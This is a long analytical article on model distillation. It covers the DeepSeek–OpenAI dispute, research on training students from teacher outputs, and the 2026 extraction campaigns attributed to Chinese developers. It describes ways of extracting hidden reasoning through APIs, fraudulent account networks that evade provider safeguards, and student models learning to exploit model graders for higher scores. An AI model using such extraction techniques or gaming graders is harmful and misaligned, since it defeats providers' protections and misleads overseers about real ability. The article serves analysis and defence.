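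In the article that Scientific American reprinted, Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at the AI platform Hugging Face who refereed the *Nature* paper, told *Nature* he could not be 100 percent sure R1 had not trained on OpenAI examples. But he thought replication attempts showed that DeepSeek's recipe was probably good enough not to need them. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, called DeepSeek's rebuttal "as convincing as what we could see in any publication".

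The reproductions weaken the argument that DeepSeek must have copied o1 because it could not otherwise have caught up so fast. But they can't show what DeepSeek did, because a company that could manage without OpenAI's outputs might still use them to save time. DeepSeek knew that distillation worked well, since the January 2025 version of its paper reported that distilling R1 into Qwen2.5-32B gave better results than reinforcement learning on the same model. The reproductions don't rule out help from contamination either, because Alibaba's base models were also trained on web text that included ChatGPT's writing.

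### V3's name and R1's style

Soon after V3's release, users noticed that it sometimes claimed to be ChatGPT. In an informal test that the AI researcher Lucas Beyer posted online, V3 did so in five of eight attempts. Many people took this as proof of distillation.

Contamination can produce the same mistake. A language model cannot look up its own name, so it gives the answer its training text makes most probable. On the web, chatbots asked what they are very often reply "ChatGPT". In 2023, Google's Gemini told people who asked in Chinese that it was a chatbot made by Baidu, and hardly anyone concluded that Google had distilled Baidu's model. Developers usually correct such errors with fine-tuning examples that teach a model its name. DeepSeek lists "self-cognition" among the subjects of V3's fine-tuning data, but evidently the examples did not work reliably. Deliberate distillation would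 also explain the error if nobody had removed OpenAI's name from the collected answers, though a simple text search would have found most mentions of it. The mistake is therefore weak evidence for either explanation.

Copyleaks, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text, published a more systematic comparison in March 2025. It trained three classifiers to recognize the writing of OpenAI's models, Claude, Gemini and Meta's Llama, and attributed a text to a developer only when all three agreed. It attributed about 74 percent of R1's texts to OpenAI, which suggests that R1 writes more like OpenAI's models than like the other three.

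The Copyleaks result doesn't show how R1 came to resemble OpenAI's models. Copyleaks also tested Microsoft's Phi-4, and for nearly all of the texts its classifiers could not agree on a source. Copyleaks took this as a sign of independent training, but Microsoft has said that GPT-4 served as a teacher for its Phi models, including Phi-4. The method thus failed to recognize a model that had learned from OpenAI's, so neither a match nor the lack of one is good evidence of whether a model was trained on another's outputs. R1 could have picked up OpenAI's style from web pages or from V3's fine-tuning examples. If DeepSeek tuned R1 for chat benchmarks judged by an OpenAI model, that may also have pushed it toward the style without using any OpenAI text.

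### Telling contamination from collection

DeepSeek has published the weights of both V3-Base and V3, so researchers could run a style classifier on text generated by each. Text from the web would have affected V3-Base, while text that DeepSeek collected for fine-tuning would have affected only V3 and later models. If V3-Base already strongly resembled OpenAI's writing, contamination from the web would be the more likely cause. If the resemblance appeared only in V3, suspicion would shift to the fine-tuning examples, although V2.5 wrote many of those and might itself have picked up the style from the web.

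OpenAI could run a stronger test if it still has the answers it sent to the blocked accounts. Models tend to assign a higher probability to text they trained on than to similar text they have never seen. OpenAI could compare the probability V3 assigns to those answers with the probability it assigns to answers that the same OpenAI model gave other customers to similar questions. Contamination could hardly explain a clear difference, because answers sent to private accounts don't normally end up on the web. The effect could be faint, since DeepSeek went through its fine-tuning set only twice, and the test would miss answers that DeepSeek had paraphrased or used only for filtering. OpenAI has not published such a result.

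DeepSeek could provide better evidence by releasing the fine-tuning data or letting an independent auditor read it. V3's set has 1.5 million examples and R1's about 800,000, both tiny next to the pretraining data. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, a post on Springer Nature's community site, compares the *Nature* paper's not disclosing where the data came from to a chemistry experiment with undisclosed reagents. That is a fair complaint, but OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training data either. An auditor would also need some assurance that DeepSeek had handed over the files it used.

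## How much of a model's ability can be learned from its answers?

DeepSeek hasn't released its training data, but researchers can test the method OpenAI accuses it of using. Many have trained a student model on a commercial model's outputs and measured how its performance changed. In some experiments the student came close to its teacher on the chosen test, and in others it did worse than before. The results depended mostly on how capable the student already was and how narrow the target skill was.

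### The original loss function

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, gave distillation its name and its standard mathematical form. Their models sorted inputs, such as pictures of handwritten digits, into classes. Such a model computes a raw score z for each class and converts the scores into probabilities:

q_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T, the temperature, is normally 1. Higher temperatures make the probabilities more even. A model that gives three classes 90, 9 and 1 percent at T = 1 gives them about 70, 22 and 7 percent at T = 2. The researchers raised the temperature because a confident teacher puts nearly all its probability on one class, and the information about which wrong answers are nearly right is in the tiny probabilities it gives the others.

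Both models run at the same high temperature while training adjusts the student's weights to reduce a quantity called the loss:

loss = −T² Σ_i p_i log q_i − λ log q_c

Here p_i and q_i are the teacher's and the student's softened probabilities for class i. The term with λ trains the student to predict the correct class c, using the student's ordinary probability at T = 1. The researchers got the best results when λ was small. Softening reduces the first term's effect on the weights, and the factor T² restores it.

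On the digit pictures, a large teacher network made 67 errors. A smaller student network made 146 when it learned from the labelled pictures alone, and 74 when it also learned to match the teacher's probabilities at a temperature of 20. In another run, the student's training set contained no pictures of a 3. After one number in the student was corrected, it still recognized 98.6 percent of the 3s in the test. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the teacher's probabilities for pictures of other digits.

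### Learning from text alone

API customers usually see text and no probabilities. Training on text moves the student toward the same target, only more slowly. To see why, set T to 1 and drop the term with λ. The remaining loss then splits into two parts, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains:

−Σ_i p_i log q_i = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

The teacher's entropy, H(p) = −Σ_i p_i log p_i, measures how unpredictable the teacher is, and training the student does not change it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(p‖q) = Σ_i p_i log(p_i / q_i), measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's, and it is zero only when they are identical. Reducing the loss therefore means reducing the divergence.

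Now suppose the customer sees only the token the provider's software picked. If it picked token i, fine-tuning on that token uses the loss −log q_i. The software picks token i with probability p_i, so over many samples the average loss approaches −Σ_i p_i log q_i, the same expression as before.

Suppose the teacher gives three possible tokens probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, and the student gives them 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. A customer who can see the teacher's probabilities can calculate the student's loss directly, and it is 0.867. A customer who sees only text gets a loss of 0.693 on 70 percent of the samples, 1.204 on 25 percent and 1.609 on 5 percent, which also averages 0.867. Of that, 0.746 is the teacher's entropy and 0.121 is divergence, which training can reduce. Sampling also gives the correct average loss for whole answers, because the log-probability of an answer is the sum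 of the log-probabilities of its tokens.

Training a student model only on a teacher's text began in machine translation. *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (2016) trained the student on one high-probability translation of each sentence, so the student didn't learn the full range of translations the teacher could give.

Zhao and Zhu (2023), in *Towards the Fundamental Limits of Knowledge Transfer over Finite Domains*, worked out how many extra samples make up for the missing probabilities in the worst case. Let S be the number of different prompts, A the number of possible answers and n the number of samples. Leaving out constants, the student's remaining error shrinks like this:

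| What the customer sees | Remaining error | Samples needed for an error of 0.1 if S = 1,000 and A = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | √(S·A / n) | 10,000,000 |
| Answers, each with its probability | S·A / n | 1,000,000 |
| Probabilities of all possible answers | S / n | 10,000 |

In this example, the customer needs a thousand times as many samples when the probabilities are hidden. The real increase is probably much smaller. The theory treats every prompt as unrelated to the others, but a language model that learns from one algebra problem usually gets better at similar ones. Zhao and Zhu also show that learning from answers alone is much faster when the teacher gives one answer nearly all the probability, as language models do for many of the tokens they write.

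A smaller divergence doesn't guarantee a more capable student. In *Correcting or Continuing?* (2026), researchers distilled into students that could already solve some hard competition problems. The divergence kept falling during training, even while accuracy on new problems declined. The experiments in *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-$K$ Censored API Access* (2026) also separated the two, this time with an API that revealed only the most probable tokens. The researchers there measured ability directly, as the share of the teacher's advantage that the student acquires:

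share recovered = (student after − student before) / (teacher − student before)

A share of 100 percent means the student matches the teacher on that test. It says nothing about other tests.

### Imitating ChatGPT in 2023

The best-known negative result is from 2023, when many people believed that cheap copies of ChatGPT had nearly caught up with it. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained student models with 1.5 to 13 billion weights on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data. Most of the data was conversations that ChatGPT users had posted online, which the researchers could collect without using the API.

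In a blind comparison, crowd workers rated about 70 percent of answers from the best model trained on ChatGPT's output as equal to or better than ChatGPT's own. But on tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem solving, models trained this way did no better than the base models they started from, and sometimes did worse. They had learned ChatGPT's style, including when to use lists. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the trained model also used one 81 percent of the time, up from 13 percent before training. For comparison, ChatGPT used a list again 83 percent of the time when asked the same question twice.

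The researchers then tried a narrower goal. They had ChatGPT write 6,000 short trivia questions and answers modelled on a benchmark called Natural Questions, and trained new student models on them. The 13-billion-weight model's benchmark score rose from 20 to 27, while ChatGPT scored 31. Training on broad conversations had lowered the model's score to 15.

Gudibande and colleagues concluded that copying ChatGPT's abilities broadly would require either far more imitation data or a better base model. Developers have since built much better base models, and the imitation data has changed too. ChatGPT's answers in 2023 were mostly short and contained little reasoning.

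### Learning from reasoning traces

OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning, which raised the question of whether another model could still learn long reasoning from o1's answers. Huang, Zou and colleagues at Shanghai Jiao Tong University tried this in November 2024, two months before R1. For *O1 Replication Journey* (2024), they collected tens of thousands of long solutions from OpenAI's o1 models and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-72B, an open model from Alibaba, on them. According to *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024), they got around the hidden reasoning by prompting o1-mini, a smaller version of o1, to expand the summary that customers can see.

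The student model solved 13 of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, one more than o1-preview. The paper's abstract describes this as outperforming o1-preview, but a one-problem lead could easily be chance. The student also scored well below its teacher, o1-mini, which solved 21. The comparison leaves out the student's score before distillation, so it doesn't show how much o1-mini's solutions helped.

A university group got usable reasoning out of the o1 models with prompts alone. This makes the accusation against DeepSeek technically plausible, but it is not evidence that DeepSeek did the same.

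*s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, January 2025) showed how little data a strong student model needs. The researchers sent 59,029 questions to Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, whose API did return reasoning traces, and selected 1,000 that were hard, varied and cleanly formatted. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the traces for those questions took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips and raised its AIME 2024 score from 26.7 to 50.0 percent, compared with 60.0 for Gemini. The fine-tuned model reached 56.7 percent when the researchers also made it reason for longer by inserting the word "Wait" whenever it was about to stop.

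Training on all 59,000 traces took more than fifty times as much computing as training on the chosen 1,000, but raised the score only from 50.0 to 53.3 percent, or one more problem out of 30. Training on 1,000 traces picked at random gave a much lower score, 36.7 percent. An automatic grader judged only 53.6 percent of the chosen solutions correct, so the student can't have gained mainly by memorizing right answers. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that the base model had already learned a great deal of reasoning in pretraining, and that fine-tuning only activated it.

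DeepSeek ran a much larger experiment, fine-tuning six open models on 800,000 R1 outputs without any reinforcement learning. The smallest student model, with 1.5 billion weights, scored 83.9 percent on MATH-500, a set of competition math problems, while GPT-4o scored 74.6 percent. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, the student scored 33.8 percent and GPT-4o scored 49.9 percent. As in 2023, the student gained far more in the skill it practised than in general knowledge.

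The table compares the share recovered in experiments that tested the student, its starting point and its teacher. All scores are in percent.

| Student | Learned from | Test | Before | After | Teacher | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | Public ChatGPT conversations | Natural Questions | 17 | 10 | 31 | Below zero |
| LLaMA 7B | 6,000 ChatGPT trivia answers | Natural Questions | 17 | 22 | 31 | 36% |
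| LLaMA 13B | Public ChatGPT conversations | Natural Questions | 20 | 15 | 31 | Below zero |
| LLaMA 13B | 6,000 ChatGPT trivia answers | Natural Questions | 20 | 27 | 31 | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1,000 Gemini traces | AIME 2024 | 26.7 | 50.0 | 60.0 | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 800,000 R1 outputs | AIME 2024 | 26.7 | 72.6 | 79.8 | About 86% |

The last figure is approximate because the starting score belongs to the chat version of Qwen2.5-32B, and DeepSeek may have started from another version.

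These shares overstate leakage because they include what the student could have learned without the teacher. DeepSeek also trained Qwen2.5-32B by reinforcement learning alone, for more than 10,000 steps, and that model scored 47.0 percent on AIME. The distilled model scored 26 points higher, which is a better estimate of what the teacher contributed. *DeepSeek-R1* describes training without a teacher as requiring enormous computing power. But DeepSeek owned the teacher and could use its complete reasoning, which most API customers cannot do.

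### Agents

AI companies now earn much of their money from models that carry out long tasks, such as repairing software, and recent research has tested whether a student model can learn this skill from a teacher model's outputs too. Each training example records a whole task. In *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (2026), which used four teachers including Claude Opus 4.6, the records contain the teacher's analysis, plan and commands at every turn, along with the computer's output. An API customer can log most of this.

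The number of jobs given to the teacher model can be modest. *SWE-Next* (2026) selected 3,700 records by Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5-mini, each with at most 40 steps, for a total of no more than 148,000 exchanges. *Open-SWE-Traces* (2026) contains more than 200,000 records from two open models, MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3.5-122B. Student models trained on this collection solved 61.7 percent of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, which asks a model to fix real software faults, and 36.8 percent in the harder SWE-bench Pro. These scores show that text-only training can produce a capable software agent, but they don't measure how much a closed American model would leak, since anyone can download both teachers.

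A student model copies its teacher's mistakes along with its skill. *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026) points out that fine-tuning on the record of a job teaches the student every step in it, including unsupported guesses and pointless repetition. Developers usually keep only the records of successful jobs, but these can still contain bad steps.

In *PROOF-Gen* (2026), a student model outperformed the model that had generated its training data. GPT-4o carried out customer-service tasks for an imaginary telecom company, and the researchers used advice from the stronger GPT-5.1 to repair its failures. A four-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the results rose from 13.2 to 52.9 percent on the benchmark, where GPT-4o scored 20.5 percent. Part of the added ability presumably came from GPT-5.1. Training on the successful attempts alone didn't raise the completion rate for either of the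 two student models on either benchmark.

### Why the results differ

How much a student model learns from a teacher's answers depends mostly on the student's own ability. With the same 800,000 R1 outputs, DeepSeek's Qwen students scored 28.9 percent on AIME at 1.5 billion weights, 55.5 at 7 billion, 69.7 at 14 billion and 72.6 at 32 billion. Size was not the only factor, since a Llama student with 70 billion weights scored 70.0, below the 32-billion Qwen student. In *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026), the teacher was a system that called a model up to 85 times per problem. Even with longer training and more adjustable weights, a 1.7-billion-weight student performed well below that system, but a 4-billion-weight student performed better than it.

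V3-Base is far larger than any student in these experiments, so it could probably make better use of a teacher's answers. It may also have had less to gain. In *Correcting or Continuing?*, accuracy fell in students that were already competent, while the same training code helped different models in other tests. Those other tests changed several things at once, so it's unclear whether competence caused the drop.

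General ability is harder to copy than a narrow skill. In the 2023 experiments, 6,000 examples taught a narrow skill, but a far larger collection of conversations produced no general improvement. Training a narrow skill can also weaken other abilities. In *ReAD* (2026), larger token budgets improved the targeted ability by less and less and did more damage to the others. A developer who wants to copy all of a teacher model's abilities has to write good prompts for each one and mix them carefully. Refusals also transfer unevenly. Gudibande and colleagues' student models produced less toxic text as they learned from ChatGPT, which often declined requests for such text. The Shanghai group trained a general Qwen model on mathematics solutions only, and its average safety score fell from 94.3 to 93.0 percent.

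Reasoning traces usually teach more than bare answers, but by how much depends on the test. In *The Distillation Game* (2026), researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, on outputs from three commercial ones:

| Training data | GSM8K (school mathematics) | MATH (competition problems) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.76% | 1.01% |
| Questions and answers only | 3.43% | 11.25% |
| Gemini 3 Flash traces | 51.75% | 12.09% |
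| Claude Sonnet 4.6 traces | 53.57% | 16.33% |
| GPT-5.4 mini traces | 54.78% | 14.83% |

Nearly all the improvement on school mathematics came from the traces. On the harder problems, they added between one and five points over answers alone. The model started below one percent on school mathematics, which is very low even for a small model, so part of its gain there may come from learning to work through a problem and present the result in the expected form. Summaries of the reasoning, the form OpenAI offers its customers, taught less than full traces but still helped.

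Experiments on small students may exaggerate how much a provider protects its model by showing only a summary of its reasoning. In *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a model with 0.6 billion weights needed a complete worked solution, while one with 1.7 billion could use a short summary. The researchers inferred this from how closely each kind of help matched the adjustments that would improve the student, and didn't measure the student's ability after training. If the pattern holds for larger models, a student of V3's size would lose less when the provider hides the full trace, but nobody has shown that it holds at that size.

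Many of the best scores come from tests that closely resemble the training data. Gudibande and colleagues generated their trivia set from ten of the benchmark's own validation questions. Muennighoff and colleagues removed questions that shared eight-word sequences with their tests, but their pool still included AIME problems from 1983 to 2021, and they tested on AIME 2024. The same training raised the AIME score by 23 points but the score on GPQA, which depends more on scientific knowledge, by only 7.6 points, from 49.0 to 56.6 percent. The Shanghai group also tested a general Qwen model that had learned from 10,750 mathematics examples. Its scores for overall answer quality rose by 6 to 10 points, while its accuracy on short factual questions fell slightly.

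### The teacher as a grader

A developer can also ask the teacher to grade the student's attempts and use the grades as rewards for reinforcement learning. This training raises the average reward r(y) over answers y that the student wrote, so the teacher supplies only the reward. Imitation instead lowers the average of −log q(y) over answers that the teacher wrote, where q(y) is the probability the student assigns to y.

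If a student model writes 16 attempts at a problem, each 2,000 tokens long, and the teacher model grades each attempt with one token, training uses the teacher's 16 tokens to adjust the probability of 32,000 student tokens. Imitation would need 32,000 tokens of teacher output to train on as much text. A grade contains very little information, at most one bit if it is pass or fail, but it is useful because the student already produces good answers some of the time and the grade shows which ones to reinforce. The teacher still has to read all 32,000 tokens, so a provider that counts input as well as output would see the traffic.

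The developer can also train its own grading model on the grades, as DeepSeek did with V3's judgments. DeepSeek used four judgments for each of 66,000 pairs of answers, so getting the same number from a competitor would take 264,000 very short replies. The developer could then grade any number of attempts without sending the competitor another request.

A developer who has only a teacher model's answers can use them to build a grader for the student model. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Ye et al., 2025) trained a second model to tell the student's answers from those of GPT-5-Chat, and rewarded the student for answers that looked like the teacher's. Both models improved in turn. The student, with 14 billion weights, beat ordinary imitation and became comparable to GPT-5-Chat on a set of everyday chat prompts. This result may overstate the student's ability, because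 GPT-4o was the judge, and in 2023 human judges and GPT-4 both rated imitation models far higher than their factual accuracy warranted.

A few studies compare grading with imitation directly. In *Communicative On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a student model could consult a stronger model while working on long agent tasks. The student scored 59.8 on the main test when the researchers used the consultations to grade its own attempts, against 55.4 when it imitated the responses it received. The improvement lasted after the researchers removed the stronger model. On two outside benchmarks for agents, the nine-billion-weight student came within 0.3 points of a larger model of the same generation. *Scaling of Search and Learning* reports an earlier finding by the Shanghai group that o1-mini's marks for individual solution steps produced a better grading model than an established automatic method.

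Model graders make mistakes, and a student model under heavy training learns to exploit those mistakes. *DeepSeek-R1* describes model graders as reliable when there is a short answer to check against and much less reliable for long, open-ended writing. DeepSeek also abandoned step-by-step grading, partly because its models learned to raise their scores without improving. Any developer who uses a model as a grader faces these problems, whoever owns the grader.

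### What imitation cannot provide

A student model trained only to imitate its teacher rarely outperforms it. The training loss is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's, so a perfect imitator would make the same errors. In the experiments above that trained a student on one model's unaltered outputs and reported the teacher's score, the student scored lower than the teacher.

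A student model can sometimes outperform its teacher. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani et al., 2025) found that some students predicted ordinary text better than their teachers did. A developer can also discard the teacher's wrong answers. If a teacher solves a type of problem 40 percent of the time and the student trains only on the correct solutions, the student could in principle do better than 40 percent. This requires a way to check the answers, and it doesn't help with problems the teacher never solves. Developers with enough computing power can also train the student further with reinforcement learning. DeepSeek did not do this for its distilled models but expected that it would improve them substantially.

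Distillation also doesn't replace pretraining. Busbridge and colleagues, most of them at Apple, distilled models of 143 million to 12.6 billion weights, using up to 512 billion tokens. Distillation was more efficient than ordinary training when the teacher already existed and the student's computing budget was limited, but ordinary training caught up with enough data or computing. A stronger teacher sometimes produced a worse student, because the student could no longer imitate it. The researchers trained the students on the teacher's probability for every possible next token, which API customers do not get.

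A competitor could in principle buy a whole pretraining set from an API, but it would be very expensive. At GPT-4o's late-2024 price of $10 per million tokens, 14.8 trillion tokens, the size of V3's pretraining set, would have cost $148 million. DeepSeek reported a computing cost of $5.6 million for V3. A competitor therefore has good reason to pretrain on web text and buy only the data that improves post-training, which can cost very little. At the same price, the 1,000 traces in the *s1* experiment would have cost $100 if each had been 10,000 tokens long.

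A student model has its own architecture and does not receive the teacher's weights. It may be slower or more expensive to run for the same quality of answer. A distiller who later wants an ability that the first prompts didn't draw out has to query the API again, which requires a working account.

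## How large were the campaigns reported in 2026?

Researchers have improved student models with between 1,000 and 800,000 teacher outputs. Most of the campaigns that American companies reported in 2026 were much larger. Anthropic alone has attributed more than 200 million exchanges with Claude to Chinese developers. Some of those exchanges probably never became training data, and Anthropic has not published the records behind its counts.

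### The counts

On February 23, 2026, Anthropic accused three companies of generating over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. DeepSeek, the main company in the 2025 dispute, therefore accounted for less than one percent of the reported exchanges.

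MiniMax mainly sought examples of Claude writing code as an agent and operating other software. Moonshot sought these too, along with data analysis, image understanding and help with agents that use a computer, and later tried to obtain Claude's reasoning. DeepSeek asked for reasoning and grades, and also had Claude write censorship-safe alternatives to questions about dissidents, party leaders and authoritarianism. Those rewriting requests are hard to explain as ordinary benchmarking, and Anthropic thinks DeepSeek wanted to train its own models to steer conversations away from those subjects.

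Anthropic next accused Alibaba. According to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, Anthropic counted 28.8 million exchanges by Alibaba-affiliated operators between April 22 and June 5. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) accused seven Chinese developers and gave counts for five. The last column shows each count divided by the number of days.

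| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai outside China) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

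The totals cover different periods, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026), so they can't be used to rank the companies by activity. At its July rate, DeepSeek would have reached about 80 million exchanges in three months, more than three times Moonshot's total.

The two Alibaba counts are hard to reconcile without more detail. At most 28.8 million of the 151 million exchanges can belong to the earlier count. Most of the remaining 122 million or more would have to fall in the eight weeks after June 5, at over two million a day, compared with 640,000 a day before. Either the campaign more than tripled in speed or Anthropic later traced more of the spring traffic to Alibaba. Better tracing would also affect comparisons between February and September. Anthropic improved its detection during the year, so some of the apparent growth may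 be traffic it had previously missed.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on September 30, reported a far smaller campaign. OpenAI first saw activity in early July, then a burst on July 24 and 25, when about 4,000 users sent 16,000 requests that fit a pattern for extracting hidden reasoning. By July 28, when OpenAI says it had stopped the campaign, it had linked about 15,000 users to the activity. OpenAI described the attempts as "not necessarily successful", according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, and did not publish a success rate or name the models involved. The 16,000 figure includes only requests that fit the pattern, so it is not directly comparable with Anthropic's totals.

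In February 2026, Google described a mid-sized case in which somebody sent its Gemini models more than 100,000 prompts intended to draw out their reasoning. Google did not name a company.

The September advisory by the NSA, CISA and the FBI has only rough figures for volume but is more specific about which models the companies used. SecureWorld lists the findings on the five companies other than DeepSeek:

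| Company | American models it allegedly distilled | What it allegedly wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | Claude Fable 5, GPT-4o and other Claude, GPT and Gemini models | Training data for Kimi-K2 and K3, especially in software engineering and mathematics |
| Alibaba | Claude and GPT-5 | Better customer service and agent work in its Qwen models |
| MiniMax | Claude Code, Claude Sonnet and Opus, Gemini | Training data for its M2 model |
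| StepFun | Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku 4.5, several versions of GPT-5 | Better coding and agent work in Step 4 |
| Z.ai | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | Step-by-step reasoning |

The agencies and Anthropic agree on much of this, including Z.ai's use of Opus 4.8, but they differ on Moonshot. The agencies accuse Moonshot of training Kimi-K3 on output from Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest generally available model. Anthropic's September account of Moonshot names only Opus. The only attempt on Fable that Anthropic describes in detail is Zhipu's, which it says Zhipu abandoned.

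### What an exchange count includes

An agent that takes 40 steps to repair a program makes 40 exchanges, so MiniMax's 13 million exchanges could represent 325,000 such repairs. That would still be more than the 200,000 records in *Open-SWE-Traces*.

Anthropic says some of the exchanges were requests from the Chinese companies' own customers. Moonshot allegedly forwarded Kimi users' requests to Claude without telling them and presented Claude's answers as Kimi's. In one ten-day period it relayed almost 300,000 requests this way. That is about 30,000 a day, or an eighth of Moonshot's average traffic from May to July, if those ten days were typical. DeepSeek allegedly did the same with selected customers who used coding tools such as Claude Code. Anthropic doesn't say how many requests DeepSeek relayed, so their share of the 12.1 million is unknown.

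A relayed request becomes training data only if the company saves the answer and trains on it. Anthropic says Moonshot saved at least some of the answers and extracted reasoning from them for training. Such data could be especially useful because real requests show what customers want, which developers writing their own prompts would have to guess. Xiaomi reportedly sent its users' saved conversations through Claude to create training examples, though Anthropic found no sign that it passed Claude's answers on to those users.

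Anthropic attributes over three million exchanges to Zhipu in ten days of June but says most of them cleaned up output that Zhipu had already collected, so the same material was handled twice. Alibaba also used Claude to build training software and research model designs. This is ordinary engineering assistance rather than distillation, though it still helps a competitor, and Anthropic gives no separate figure for it. The totals may also include failed requests. One company sent over 12,000 test requests to find out which ones would expose Claude's reasoning, and Claude or Anthropic's safeguards rejected the vast majority.

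The counts are also incomplete. SenseTime, one of the seven companies, allegedly bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. Those conversations would appear in Anthropic's records as other people's use. Anthropic also says MiniMax set up a reseller through a shell company to collect its users' conversations. It infers this purpose partly because the service sells only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. But a reseller in China could equally have chosen to sell only those models because customers can already get Chinese ones elsewhere.

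Anthropic counted the traffic it could detect and assign to a company. Moonshot or Zhipu could have trained on far fewer exchanges than Anthropic counted, and SenseTime could have had a substantial number of Claude transcripts even though Anthropic has no count for it.

### How the companies identified the users

Anthropic says it attributed all the campaigns with "high confidence". Its February attributions relied on network addresses, details attached to the requests, and the infrastructure behind them. In some cases, other companies had also seen the same users on their own services. Anthropic says the request details led to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. It hasn't published those details, so outsiders can't tell whether a match means an employee's email address or a much weaker link.

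Anthropic also matched the MiniMax traffic to the company's public product plans, which is good evidence. Anthropic detected the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude, nearly half of MiniMax's traffic moved to it within 24 hours. This is weaker evidence, because a reseller's ordinary customers also tend to move to a new model as soon as they can. The security agencies cite the same switch, which suggests that some of their findings come from Anthropic and do not independently confirm its account.

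Shared resellers make attribution harder. Anthropic found that some accounts in the network serving Alibaba also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. In February it described a reseller that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests. Anthropic therefore has to attribute requests individually, even within one account, and a mistake would assign one company's requests, or an unrelated customer's, to another company. It has not published an error estimate for any of the totals.

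OpenAI provides less support for its attribution. It says people working on behalf of Moonshot were behind a "core cluster" of the July activity, but it isn't sure the rest came from the same group. CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) notes that OpenAI cited no technical evidence for the link and declined to share more "for security reasons". Security researchers independently reported that they could extract hidden reasoning from the services of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in early July, and that the same attacks failed after the companies responded. Their work shows that extraction was possible at the time, but not who did it.

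Moonshot denied in July that it had created Kimi K3 through distillation, according to Tom's Hardware, and China's Ministry of Commerce called the American claims "groundless and legally unsound". No independent party has published server logs, account records or training data that would settle the matter, a point IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* made about the latest allegations in October.

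Anthropic has an incentive to report large numbers, because it competes with these companies and argues that the campaigns strengthen the case for restricting chip exports to China. That is more a reason to doubt that every exchange was distillation than to doubt that the traffic existed. Anthropic's reports include details that would be risky to invent, such as relayed requests that exposed live credentials for a Russian government database.

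Customers could test the relaying claim. Moonshot and DeepSeek publish the weights of many of their models, so a customer who saved answers from either company's paid service could calculate how probable those answers are under the published weights. Answers that Claude wrote should be much less probable than the model's own. Anthropic could make the test easier by publishing the dates of Moonshot's ten-day period.

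### Tokens and money

None of the companies has published how many tokens its exchanges contained. Suppose each of the 16 million exchanges reported in February produced between 2,000 and 10,000 tokens of output:

16 million × 2,000 = 32 billion tokens
16 million × 10,000 = 160 billion tokens

The estimate is between 0.2 and 1.1 percent of the 14.8 trillion tokens used to pretrain V3. Post-training is the better comparison. DeepSeek fine-tuned V3 on 1.5 million examples, and the February campaigns collected more than ten times as many answers, although the many answers in a 40-step job may count as one example.

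Around the start of 2026, Anthropic charged $15 per million output tokens for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and $25 for Opus 4.5. The output would have cost $480,000 to $2.4 million from Sonnet, or $800,000 to $4 million from Opus. Customers also pay for input, and agents send a lot of it because each request repeats much of the earlier work. At 20,000 input tokens per exchange, input would add $960,000 for Sonnet or $1.6 million for Opus, before any discount for repeated text.

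The highest total is $5.6 million, which happens to equal the computing cost DeepSeek gave for V3. If an American frontier model cost $100 million to train, the total would be less than six percent of that. The saving would have come from replacing human work. The output for one answer would have cost between 3 and 25 cents, while an expert paid $50 an hour to write two good solutions an hour would cost $25 per solution.

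Under the same assumptions, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would contain 300 billion to 1.5 trillion output tokens, costing between $7.6 million and $38 million at $25 per million tokens. The higher token count would equal a tenth of V3's pretraining text, far more than a supplement to a fine-tuning set. But Alibaba wanted agent tasks as well as reasoning, and an agent's answer at each step may be just a short command. At an average of 500 tokens per exchange, the total would fall to about 75 billion tokens and $1.9 million. The token count matters more to the estimate than the number of exchanges, and Anthropic could easily publish it.

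The companies may also have paid much less than the list price. The security agencies describe a gray market that resells access at a fraction of official prices, and Anthropic says some accounts used stolen payment cards and credentials. In those cases, Anthropic or the theft victims paid part of the cost.

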